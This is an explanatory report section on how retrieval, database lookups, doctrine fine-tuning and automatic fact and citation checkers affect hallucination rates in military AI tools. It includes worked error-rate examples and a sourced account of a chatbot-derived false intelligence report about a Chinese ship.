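The officer's question now goes to both indexes. Keyword search finds "ATP 3-90.4" exactly, but it will miss a rule about crossings "between sunset and sunrise" if the officer asks about "night". Randolph and colleagues encountered this mismatch, and unusual acronyms also made their results much worse. Meaning search handles the sunset example, but it may treat the M2A3 and M2A4 Bradleys as nearly the same. Many tools therefore combine the two, as Park and colleagues did to find supporting evidence when they wrote training answers for their SALUTE model.

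A ranking step decides which passages the model will receive. Often a second model compares the question with each candidate passage and reorders the list. Mahawar, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Air Force Policy and Logistics Compliance*, tested this reordering on 17 questions about one Air Force manual. They gave each question 1 point if the right passage came first, ½ if it came second, ⅓ if it came third, and so on, then averaged the points. Reordering raised the score from 0.418 to 0.528. Even then, the right passage came first for at most 8 of the 17 questions, so a tool that gave the model only the top result would have missed the right passage more than half the time.

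Retrieval tools rank documents by their similarity to the question. Unless the tool also uses each file's date and status, a superseded edition that happens to match the officer's wording can come first.

Finally, the model answers, usually after being told to use only the supplied passages and to cite them. It may still go beyond them. John Bohannon, a vice president at the defence software company Primer, gives two examples in *Introducing RAG-Verification*. The source text reported a claim by the FSB, Russia's security service, that British special forces had tried to help Ukrainian troops land on a sandbar. One answer reversed the roles and had Ukrainians assisting a British operation. Another got the story right but added a true detail that was not in the source, that the FSB is Russia's federal security service.

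Randolph and colleagues found that when their models added information missing from the source, they were almost always spelling out an acronym the document had not defined. Such additions are harmless until the subject changes and the same acronym means something else. In older US Army logistics documents, FSB stands for "forward support battalion", and the same habit could lead a model to expand it as the name of the Russian intelligence service.

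### An error rate in two parts

The steps before the answer determine whether the model receives the right passage. Call the chance that it does *c*. Let *e*₁ be the share of answers that are false when the model has the right passage, and *e*₀ the share that are false when it doesn't. The overall error rate is then

E = c·e₁ + (1 − c)·e₀

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model is wrong 3% of the time when it has the passage and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 27 wrong among the 900 where the search succeeded and 40 wrong among the 100 where it failed. The overall error rate is 6.7%, and more than half of the errors come from failed searches.

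| Illustrative case | *c* | *e*₁ | *e*₀ | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 3% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Model declines more often without the passage | 90% | 3% | 10% | 3.7% |
| Search finds the passage more often | 95% | 3% | 40% | 4.9% |
| Model misreads passages half as often | 90% | 1.5% | 40% | 5.4% |
| Each answer needs two passages | 81% | 3% | 40% | 10.0% |

In this example, a model that declines to answer more often reduces errors more than a better search or a more careful reader would. It also leaves about 30 more blanks per 1,000 questions, which an officer has to fill in by hand. Even a perfect search would leave 3% of answers wrong, or six errors in a product with 200 facts.

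The last row describes the bridge question, which needs both the rule and its exception. If the search has a 90% chance of finding each, and the two chances are independent, it finds both only 81% of the time. Many questions about orders are of this kind, because a unit's task, boundary and timing are often in different paragraphs or annexes. In *A KNOWLEDGE GRAPH IS ALL YOU NEED*, Streilen, Brooks and colleagues (2025) tested a search method for the Air Force that follows links between pieces of information instead of treating each passage separately.

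Retrieval is worth having only if E is lower than the model's error rate from memory. E will always be lower for tomorrow's phase lines, because no model has learned them. For the range of a well-known missile, a strong model may already be wrong less than 6.7% of the time. Failed searches can also raise *e*₀ above the error rate from memory, because models sometimes disregard what they have learned when an irrelevant passage precedes the question.

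### Measurements on military text

The obvious test of retrieval is to ask one model the same military questions with and without the documents. Military institutes have built many retrieval tools but have published few such comparisons. Nangia and Wardwell (2025) planned one in *Leveraging Generative AI for Validating the Quality of DoD Acquisition Packages*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. They used NIPRGPT, the Air Force chatbot, to check Navy purchasing documents against the rules, but the results they give measure its agreement with human reviewers. The chatbot matched 4 of 5 reviewer comments on one document and 6 of 7 on another. They interpret the rise from 80% to 86% as learning, but one more match on the first document or one fewer on the second would reverse it.

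An incomplete document collection can also cause errors. The contract files that NIPRGPT checked left out clauses that were in attachments, so the chatbot could flag a clause as missing when it was elsewhere in the contract. A staff that loads an order without its annexes, where most of the numbers are, would have the same problem.

Other projects leave open how retrieval affects the error rate. Zhao and MacKinnon (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Learn, Optimize, and Wargame Strategic Laydown and Dispersal*, added retrieval to a Naval Postgraduate School system that recommends where to base Navy units, so that a language model could explain the recommendations. *MA-Bench* (2026) notes that COA-GPT's developers gave their model extracts from doctrine to write courses of action, but judged the results by simulated battles, not by whether they followed the doctrine. In Air University's *Trustworthy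 Integration of Large Language Models*, two Air Force organisations list as a research topic how best to add Air Force data to a model while minimising hallucinations.

Randolph and colleagues come closest to measuring *e*₁ and *e*₀. They took questions from an existing Air Force knowledge test whose source publications had since changed, so some answers were no longer in the current text. An expert identified the missing answers. They then ran the tool on each question twice, once with the whole publication to search and once with only the section that the question cited.

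| Result | Whole publication | Cited section only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the text: tool got it right | 72.7% | 64% |
| Answer in the text: tool reported it missing | 6.1% | 24% |
| Answer not in the text: tool gave a false answer | 33.3% | 11.8% |
| Answer not in the text: tool gave an irrelevant answer | 11.1% | 0% |

The third row corresponds to *e*₀. With a whole publication to draw on, the tool found something that looked like an answer a third of the time when there was none. The first two rows give an upper bound on *e*₁. With the whole publication, at most 21% of answers were false when the right text was available, and the true figure is probably lower because the 21% includes vague and incomplete answers.

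These percentages come from very small counts. They fit a test of 46 questions, four of which the expert considered too vague to answer. If so, the 33.3% is three false answers out of nine and the 11.8% is two out of 17. Searching the whole publication also produced 24 right answers, against 16 for the narrower search, so the narrower search was not clearly better. The models are old, and the team did not test them without documents.

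Garrison, Fisher and Berge (2024), in *Talk to the NDAA*, found the same weakness in a larger set of answers. They work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that advises the Pentagon, and tested GPT-4 and Mistral 7B on the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill. They asked eight questions under 24 settings, varying the length of the passages and the number the model received, from two to seven. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated 89% of Mistral's answers faithful to the passages but only 77% of its own.

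Most of the failures came from questions that the bill did not directly answer. Both models did well when asked what the bill funds in Taiwan. But the bill mentions amphibious warships and not amphibious vehicles, and GPT-4 failed the faithfulness check in 58% of its answers about the vehicles. The bill also doesn't mention artificial intelligence in the Coast Guard, and in some answers GPT-4 tried to connect the Coast Guard with AI provisions elsewhere in the text. Passage length made little difference by comparison.

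GPT-4's 23% failure rate includes failures other than hallucination. Asked which study of recruiting was the highest priority, GPT-4 replied that the text did not rank the studies, and the judge failed this cautious answer.

Mahawar and colleagues report their small model's accuracy only relative to NIPRGPT's. It achieved 88% of NIPRGPT's accuracy on ten questions about the Air Force manual and 256% on 12 questions about another document. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, NIPRGPT scored at most 39% on the second set. Twelve questions are too few to rank the two systems. High-school students carried out the project with an Air Force officer and university supervisors.

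Primer's figures are a vendor's claims. Bohannon puts the error rate of retrieval systems built on models such as GPT-4 at between 5% and 10%, and says that Primer's checking software cuts it to 0.1%. He describes no test set and does not say whether the rates are per claim or per answer. Primer also counts true details that the model adds, such as the expansion of "FSB", as errors, so its 10% may not be comparable with other error rates.

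### Evidence from other fields

The effect of retrieval on error rates has been measured better in law than in the military. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research tools that search collections of cases and statutes. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, hallucinated in roughly a sixth to a third of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

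Law, like doctrine, is awkward to retrieve from because courts overrule old decisions, rules have exceptions in other documents, and a ruling from the wrong court, like a rule from the wrong headquarters, may not apply. The products probably did not run on exactly the model that the researchers tested alone, so the gap between that model's 43% and the products' rates does not isolate the effect of retrieval. The tests also date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to the same products now.

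A cleaner and much newer comparison uses a fictional world. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on German texts about Aventuria, the setting of a role-playing game. Without retrieval, both scored close to the minimum, about 1.3 on questions that needed one passage and 1.2 on those that needed several. Every version with retrieval did far better. The few correct answers from memory concerned facts that also hold in the real world, such as how mangroves take root.

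The larger model did no better from memory than the smaller one, but it made different mistakes, naming things that exist elsewhere in Aventuria instead of inventing new ones. A military equivalent would be assigning a real battalion that belongs to another division. The comparison is close because an operation order also describes a small world of names, lines and timings that no training text contains, so even a larger model needs the document for that material.

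### Training the model on doctrine instead

The alternative to retrieval is to train a model further on military publications so that it learns their content. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes an early Army attempt at this, three generations of a small model called TRACLM. The Army's Research and Analysis Center trained it on more than 4,300 unclassified publications, or about 80 million word pieces. For the third version, a larger model called Mixtral turned the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers. The team mixed these with 300,000 general ones and trained a version of Mistral 7B on the combined set.

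The test consisted of 577 multiple-choice questions from officer education and four sets of 10,000 items about Army prose, with tasks such as filling in a missing word or deciding whether one sentence follows another.

| Model | 577 exam questions | Average of the four prose tests |
|---|---|---|
| TRACLM, third version | 69.9% | 75.7% |
| Mistral 7B with general training only | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.3% | 63.0% |
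| Llama 3 8B | 72.9% | 66.4% |

Training on doctrine made TRACLM score nine points higher on the exam than a general version of Mistral 7B. But Llama 3, a newer model of about the same size with no special training, scored three points higher than TRACLM. TRACLM had a clear lead only on the prose tests, which measure familiarity with how the Army writes more than knowledge of facts. The exam is also flawed because some questions came from online study cards that contained outdated test items.

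Ruiz and Sell print a sample exchange in which TRACLM lists the eight principles of sustainment, the Army's term for supply, maintenance and similar support. They describe the answer as "perfect recall", but only seven of the eight are right. The model lists "awareness" where the Army's sustainment manual, ADP 4-0, has "integration". The two specialists missed this error in a fluent list, even though they were examining the answer to show how good it was. A tool with ADP 4-0 in its collection could have copied the list and cited the paragraph. Ruiz and Sell left tests of retrieval to future work.

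SALUTE, published in September 2026, is a far more thorough attempt. Park and colleagues collected 8,119 public documents from the American services, then removed duplicates and the passages that scored lowest for quality. They set aside 1,200 passages and wrote the test questions from those, so that the model could not repeat text it had trained on. Five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 of the questions and accepted them all, though their standard allowed each question to fail one criterion.

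The team then trained an eight-billion-parameter model in three stages. It first continued the text of the documents, then practised on questions and answers, and finally learned to prefer good answers to subtly flawed ones. Testing the stages separately shows how much each contributed:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions (average of four ratings, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before military training | 72.0% | 56.0 |
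| After the documents only | 78.5% | 60.7 |
| After questions and answers only | 80.3% | 62.1 |
| After both | 85.1% | 63.5 |
| After all three stages | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, no military training | 78.1% | 62.8 |
| GPT-5, no military training | 92.2% | 72.3 |

The whole programme gained 8.5 points on the open questions, while using a general model almost four times as large gained 6.8. GPT-5 did better than either without any military training, just as Llama 3 had beaten TRACLM on the exam. Specialised training therefore makes most sense for a force that has to run a small model on its own computers. The main results include no model with retrieval, so they do not show whether putting the same effort into search would have worked better.

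Retrieval makes it easier to keep facts current. When the Army publishes a new edition of a manual, a staff can replace the file in its collection the same day. The final TRACLM model took 26 hours to train, or about 72 including the time to generate its questions, and a model trained on the new edition may still answer from the old one. A model that relies on training alone also can't give an officer a source passage to check an answer against.

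The two methods can complement each other. Training on military text could lower *e*₁ by helping a model read acronyms and jargon, and training it to decline could lower *e*₀. But small models may have little room for documents. TRACLM could process only 4,096 word pieces at a time, about 3,000 words, and Ruiz and Sell saw it hallucinate more as it approached that limit.

### The 3.2% figure in the sdLM paper

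*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) reports a 3.2% hallucination rate on military facts for a 70-billion-parameter planning model trained on doctrine and campaign histories. The paper does not support this remarkably low figure, which appears only once, in a list of limitations, and is just below the paper's target of 3.5%. The paper mentions a test set of 5,000 factual questions but reports no score on it.

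Other numbers in the paper conflict. Its doctrine collection holds 520 million word pieces in about 40,000 pages, or 13,000 per page. Elsewhere, 200 pages of doctrine fit into 32,768 word pieces, or 164 per page. A full printed page usually holds several hundred. The model also processed 2.048 trillion word pieces in its first stage of training from a collection of 2 billion, so it went through the same texts about a thousand times. The authors, who work at universities in Denmark and Turkey, report successful deployment on American secret and top-secret networks but name no agency that uses the system. Until they publish the test behind the 3.2%, that figure can't be treated as a measured error rate for this model or for military models in general.

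## Databases and classified sources

Retrieval gives a model a passage to read, and the model can misread the passage or add to it. A database lookup leaves the model less to do, because the model specifies which fact the draft needs and ordinary software fetches the value from a table. Much of the information a staff needs is already in tables, such as unit lists, equipment status and the enemy's order of battle (its units and their strength, equipment and locations).

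### How a lookup works

Suppose the brigade's equipment database contains these three rows:

| Task force | Team | Vehicle | On hand | Ready | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-901 | B | M2A4 Bradley | 14 | 11 | 13 May, 1800 |
| 2-901 | C | M2A4 Bradley | 14 | 13 | 13 May, 1800 |
| 1-902 | B | M2A3 Bradley | 14 | 9 | 11 May, 0600 |

An officer asks how many Bradleys Team B of Task Force 2-901 can send to Hill 214. The tool shows the model the names of the table's columns, and the model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases:

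```
SELECT ready FROM vehicles
WHERE task_force = '2-901' AND team = 'B'
```

The software runs the query and returns 11. The model does not have to recall the number, and an officer who doubts it can read the query and run it again.

A document search returns something for almost any question, even one the collection cannot answer. If the officer asks about Team G by mistake, the search may return a passage about Team C, whereas a database query returns nothing because no row matches. A query can also add up the ready Bradleys in Task Force 2-901 and return 24. A model working from documents would have to find both figures and add them itself.

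Empty results can mislead too. If the model writes "TF 2-901" where the table has "2-901", the query finds no rows, and the draft may list the task force as having no Bradleys. A well-designed tool matches the name against the unit names in the table before it runs the query.

A model that writes its own SQL can handle questions its developers didn't foresee, but it can also query the wrong column. Developers can instead write the queries in advance, such as "ready vehicles of unit X", and let the model pick only the query and the unit from menus.

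The number can still change when the model writes the draft. In many tools, the software puts the result into the prompt and the model writes the sentence, so the model may write 14 instead of 11 if an earlier draft in the same conversation has 14. In a stricter tool, the model writes a placeholder and the software replaces it with 11 after the model has finished, so the model can't alter the value.

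### Fixed lists of units

Software can similarly restrict a model to names on an approved list. Before the model picks each piece of text, the software sets to zero the probability of every piece that would not continue one of those names.

In the earlier artillery example, only 80 of the 240 possible battalion names were real, and only one of those battalions supported the brigade. If a model picked a name at random, the result would depend entirely on the list:

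| List that the software enforces | Names allowed | Fabricated | Real but wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the naming pattern | 240 | 67% | 33% | 0.4% |
| All active artillery battalions | 80 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Artillery supporting this brigade | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A model with the brigade's order in its prompt would do far better than chance, but the list would still determine which errors it could make. The army-wide list removes every fabrication, but only the brigade's own list substantially improves the odds of getting the right name.

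The short list of units the model chooses from needs constant updating, because headquarters move units between brigades during an operation. If a second artillery battalion joined at midnight and nobody added it to the list, the model could not name it. The list also needs a "none of these" entry. Without one, a model asked about the missing battalion would have to pick the wrong unit.

### Equipment guides and enemy orders of battle

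The US Army publishes an equipment record online, the Worldwide Equipment Guide, which exercise planners use to equip the opposing side. Each entry covers one vehicle, aircraft or weapon and lists properties such as weight, crew and range under fixed headings. A tool that copied figures from such a table would not rely on a model's recall, which can give one missile the range of another. A similar table of American bombs would have no row for the penetrating bomb in the Defense Llama advertisement, because penetrating bombs are not made in that size.

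The guide's figures are unclassified, and they describe types of equipment, not what a particular brigade owns. Looking up a missile's range in the guide means the model doesn't have to recall it, but the query must name the exact missile. The standard TOW flies 3,750 metres and a newer version reaches about 4,500, so a query for "TOW" could return either number.

The main American record of foreign forces is MIDB, the Defense Intelligence Agency database whose information on the Minab school was out of date. Its replacement is the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). Such databases cover foreign units, their equipment, and facilities such as bases and bridges.

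An enemy order of battle is less certain than a friendly one. The brigade's list of its own units is right because the brigade and its headquarters decide which units are on it. A database row that gives an enemy battalion 31 tanks may rest on one analyst's count from one photograph. If the query retrieves only the number, the AI's draft will state 31 as flatly as it states the number of Bradleys in a friendly company team. A better query also retrieves the date of the estimate and the analyst's confidence in it.

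As the name MARS suggests, its designers want software to do some of the work that MIDB leaves to people. That should keep the records more current, but it could also put a model's mistake into the official record. If software misreads a field report and stores 31 tanks as 81, every later lookup will return 81.

### Which errors remain

A lookup removes some kinds of error almost completely and does nothing about others:

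| Error | Example | Does a lookup prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent unit | An artillery battalion that the army does not have | Yes, if the model can write only listed names |
| Misremembered value | A TOW range of 8,000 metres | Yes, if the software inserts the value |
| Wrong query | 14 Bradleys on hand, when the plan needs the 11 that are ready | No |
| Wrong entity | 9 Bradleys, from Team B of the neighbouring task force | No |
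| Stale record | The bridge's load limit from before the air strike | No |
| Bad inference | "Team B can hit the far bank", from a correct range and correct positions, with a ridge in between | No |

In the last four rows, every value comes from a real record. A reviewer who looks up the 14 Bradleys will find the number 14 beside Team B's name, so the reviewer has to check the query as well as the value. If a model picks the right unit 98% of the time and the right column 98% of the time, 97% of the records are current, and the three are independent, only 93% of the answers will be right, even though none of the errors come from the model's memory.

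No error rate for lookups in a military database seems to be public. The closest evidence comes from the system for English planning notices, which located boundaries far more accurately than a model alone. It combined gazetteer lookups with other map software, so the separate effect of the lookups is unknown.

### What a classified network adds

Most of the facts in a wartime order or intelligence report are secret, so a model without classified records has to leave them blank or guess. On a classified network, it can draw on unit locations, intercepted communications and the true performance of weapons. In a memo on its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the Pentagon promises models to three million personnel "at all classification levels".

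A commercial model moved to a secret network has still been trained mostly on public text, and it receives classified facts only when a search or lookup puts them in the prompt.

Classified records also have gaps that the model cannot detect. Intelligence agencies divide their material into compartments, and a properly built tool shows users only what they are allowed to see. Suppose three reports mention a ship, and one of them, from an agent who saw its cargo, is in a compartment closed to the analyst. The search returns two reports, as it would if the third did not exist. The analyst cannot see the third report either, but may know that another office tracks such ships and can telephone it.

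Intelligence reports contradict each other more often than manuals do, and the WARBENCH models handled conflicting reports badly. Some intelligence material is also deliberately false. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, warned in August that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He also said AI had sped up intelligence analysis, making once-impossible missions possible. An analyst's tool that combines secret intercepts with material from the open internet gains that speed but is also exposed to the deception.

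Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can spot a mistake. Munitions specialists outside the government found the errors in the Defense Llama advertisement because anyone could read it. Only people with the right clearance and a need to know will read a secret assessment, and outside researchers cannot test the tool that produced it.

This may also explain why no error rate for a language model on a classified network seems to be public. The Army War College used Donovan in a secret-level war game but did not count its errors. The armed forces may have run their own tests and kept the results classified.

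### The report on the Chinese ship

The most detailed public account of a hallucination in a real intelligence report is CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026). It describes a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

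*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how an analyst in Special Operations Command produced the report with a chatbot. The analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and reached the false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other.

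The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and aircraft took off. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, according to the passages of CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that they stopped the operation and the ship continued its voyage. The Jerusalem Post credits the analyst with finding the error, but in CNN's text the officials found it. The difference matters because the analyst had already read the chatbot's answer and passed it on.

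The whole account rests on four people whom CNN does not name, and not all four support every detail:

| Detail | CNN's sources for it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

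The many later articles repeat CNN's report, so they do not confirm it. The military neither confirmed nor denied the episode in any of these accounts. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, whose story appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

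Four sources agree on the outline, so a false AI-assisted report probably set an operation in motion. How close the boarding came to happening is less certain, and "almost started a war" is one person's judgement about what China would have done.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and, AFP notes, did not say where it was bound. Schuler's summary names neither the ship nor the chatbot. The chatbot could have been an old model or one of the best available, so the case is weak evidence about any particular product.

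### How the chatbot could have gone wrong

Nobody outside the investigation can tell which kind of error occurred without seeing the cargo and the analyst's conversation with the chatbot. At least three kinds are possible, and each would need a different check. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Possible error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread source | The manifest lists centrifuges for a dairy, and the chatbot reports centrifuges for enriching uranium | Reading the manifest |
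| Wrong ship | The intercept concerns another ship with a similar name | Comparing the ships' registration numbers |
| Bad inference | The manifest lists vacuum pumps, the intercept mentions a buyer with nuclear links, and the chatbot connects them | Looking for other explanations of both facts |

A lookup would help with the first two. Seagoing cargo ships have a registration number that stays the same when the name changes, and a manifest can identify goods by customs code. But databases have no field for whether goods are intended for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst has to infer that, and a database can at most show that none of its records include it.

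The third error is the hardest to catch because both facts match their sources. Formatting could also do the most damage here. An intelligence report normally separates what a source reported from what the analyst concludes. If the second use of AI put the chatbot's inference among the reported facts, readers could not tell them apart.

Alarming findings of this kind are likely to be false even when the tool is usually right. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and a chatbot flags every such ship but also 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 ships, it will flag the one carrying components and about ten others, so a flagged ship has only about a 9% chance of carrying them. The real figures are unknown, but the rarer the cargo, the more evidence a commander needs before acting on a flag.

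CNN's sources said that errors comparable to the one about the ship had happened before, and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive. The Jerusalem Post reports that several officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. An error rate can't be calculated from these accounts because nobody has published how many intelligence reports analysts write with AI or how many of those turn out to be wrong.

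### What Congress has asked

Within days of CNN's report, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Targeted News Service dates the announcement to 21 September. The three are the senior Democrats on, respectively, the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee. They asked that inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, have unrestricted access to examine the ship report and the strike on the school in Minab. They also asked whether other serious failures of AI targeting had gone undisclosed.

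The senators relied on press reports and worded their claim cautiously. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes them on "potential AI-hallucination" in intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed. It also notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. The letter names the command but adds no new evidence about the ship.

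The senators also wrote that professional rules should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", especially when a report could lead to action against a nuclear-armed country. Models still make some errors, so meeting that standard depends on the checks between the model and the reader. The senators criticised the government for weakening those checks, citing its revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI in national security. They also objected to a Pentagon strategy that they said treats governance requirements as obstacles.

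Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, raised the ship in a letter to President Trump on 29 October. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the letter mainly concerns Trump's reported use of the chatbot Grok. It cites the ship as another example of misuse, one that "could have easily precipitated a war with China". Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on subjects that included how the White House keeps records of staff members' chatbot prompts and the responses.

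Record-keeping also affects any inquiry into the ship. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives tells agencies to keep AI use and its results as a record if they rely on them in decisions or official business, but lets each agency judge when that applies. If the command did not save the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers, investigators may be able to show that the cargo claim was false but not how the chatbot produced it.

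## Automatic checks on facts and citations

Looking up facts while a model drafts prevents some errors. A checking program then looks for the rest by comparing each claim in the finished text with the authoritative record for it.

### One paragraph, claim by claim

Suppose a model has produced this version of the Kelmer paragraph:

> Task Force 2-901 Armor attacks at 0430 on 14 May to seize the Kelmer bridge at grid NB 630 417. Team B, with 14 Bradleys, overwatches from Hill 214. 2-940 Field Artillery fires in support. No vehicle crosses Phase Line AMBER until engineers have cleared the bridge of mines, as ATP 3-90.4, paragraph 19-3, requires.

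The checker first splits the paragraph into claims that can each be true or false on their own. It can write a claim as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as "Team B, has, 14 Bradleys". It also has to add details the sentence leaves out, such as which Team B is meant, because the brigade has more than one. It then sorts the claims by type, looks each one up, and flags those that don't match what it finds.

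| Claim | Record | Kind of check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force 2-901 Armor is in the brigade | Task organisation (the list of units and who commands them) | Exact | Match |
| 2-940 Field Artillery supports the brigade | Task organisation | Exact | Flag: not listed |
| The attack starts at 0430 on 14 May | Brigade's order | Exact | Match |
| Team B has 14 Bradleys | Equipment table | Exact | Flag: 14 on hand, but 11 ready |
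| The bridge is at NB 630 417 | Map index | Exact | Flag: the map has NB 417 630 |
| Phase Line AMBER exists | Map overlay | Exact | Match |
| ATP 3-90.4 is current | Publications index | Exact | Match |
| It has a paragraph 19-3 | Text of the manual | Exact | Flag: no such paragraph |
| Team B can see the bridge from Hill 214 | Elevation data | Calculation | Depends on the ground between |
| The manual requires mine clearance first | Text of the manual | Judgement | Someone has to read it |

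An exact check gives the same answer every time, but it can fail when a name is in an unfamiliar format, and it repeats any error in the record.

A claim that the checker fails to extract never gets checked. The draft does not state that Team B can see the bridge, so a program that extracts only explicit claims would miss that claim. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to extract and verify the claims in long answers. On a measure that penalises both missed and surplus claims, its extraction scored 81 out of 100 on one test and 74 on another. Some of the lost points may come only from the model wording or dividing claims differently from the answer key.

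An automatic check has to confirm that a number refers to the same thing in the draft as in the source. A checker that only searched the equipment table for a 9 would pass a draft that gave Team B nine Bradleys, even though the 9 belongs to a neighbouring task force.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured this problem in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. In 47 of the 53 cases, the number was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, run or statistic. A check that only searched for the number itself accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

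Their own checker also compares the words around each number with the labels in the file and tests whether nearby wrong values would fit equally well. It approved 85 numbers, of which 78 were right. But those 85 were only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were right too, so an officer who treated "not verified" as "false" would delete more true figures than false ones.

Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same evidence, approved 95% of the supported numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. The checker and Claude Opus 5.5 both approved 52 of the numbers that the team had not used for tuning, and 51 of those were right.

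### Whether a passage supports a claim

Deciding whether a cited paragraph backs a claim means reading it, and many automatic checkers use a language model for that.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, after altering many of the claims. One altered claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum, although the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. The models rejected nearly all the claims that reversed the source's meaning and about 86% of those with subtle changes, such as crediting the wrong person. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims, depending on the model. A brigade that used the model with the highest rate would have to recheck almost half its good citations.

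Two automatic checkers can also disagree about the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One classed 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% failed both checks.

Developers can set a checker to require more evidence before it labels a claim supported. *FactReview* (2026) describes a checker for scientific papers that had a false "supported" rate of 10.4% on a lenient setting and 6.8% on a stricter one. The stricter setting left about 22% of claims undecided, compared with 15% on the lenient one.

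Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires intelligence analysts to make their statements traceable to sources. In a list of Air Force research questions, the 55th Wing's intelligence staff ask how to verify that a model's summaries meet this standard (Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*).

### Asking the model again

Some checks use no outside source. One of them relies on the fact that a model that is guessing often guesses differently each time. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy in 2024, according to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025). *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps:

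1. Ask the same question *K* times.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "0430" and "half past four in the morning" fall into one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Let *p*ₖ be the share of answers in group *k*, and calculate *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.
4. Divide *H* by ln *K*, so that the score runs from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different).

Suppose a staff asks ten times which artillery battalion supports the brigade. The right answer is 1-940.

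| Ten answers | Score |
|---|---|
| 1-940 four times, 2-940 three times, 2-930 twice, 1-930 once | 0.56 |
| 1-940 nine times, 2-940 once | 0.14 |
| 2-940 ten times | 0 |

The last set of answers gets the best score even though every answer in it is wrong. This happens in practice. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked a small Llama 3 model each reading comprehension question ten times. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. A model that works from a superseded manual will also tend to repeat the same outdated rule.

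*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) concludes from tests on 16 models that a method with no outside knowledge can measure only how consistent or confident a model is. Searching an answer for internal contradictions has a similar limit because, as *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes, many false statements contradict nothing else in the text.

Repeated asking still catches some errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with using a model as a judge, on answers that other models had drawn from documents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeated asking caught 73% of the unsupported answers and the judge caught 82%. Judging from the paper's figures, they also flagged about 23% and 29% of the good answers, respectively. Both methods did worse on documents longer than 5,000 characters, only about two pages.

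### Quote-back and the second model

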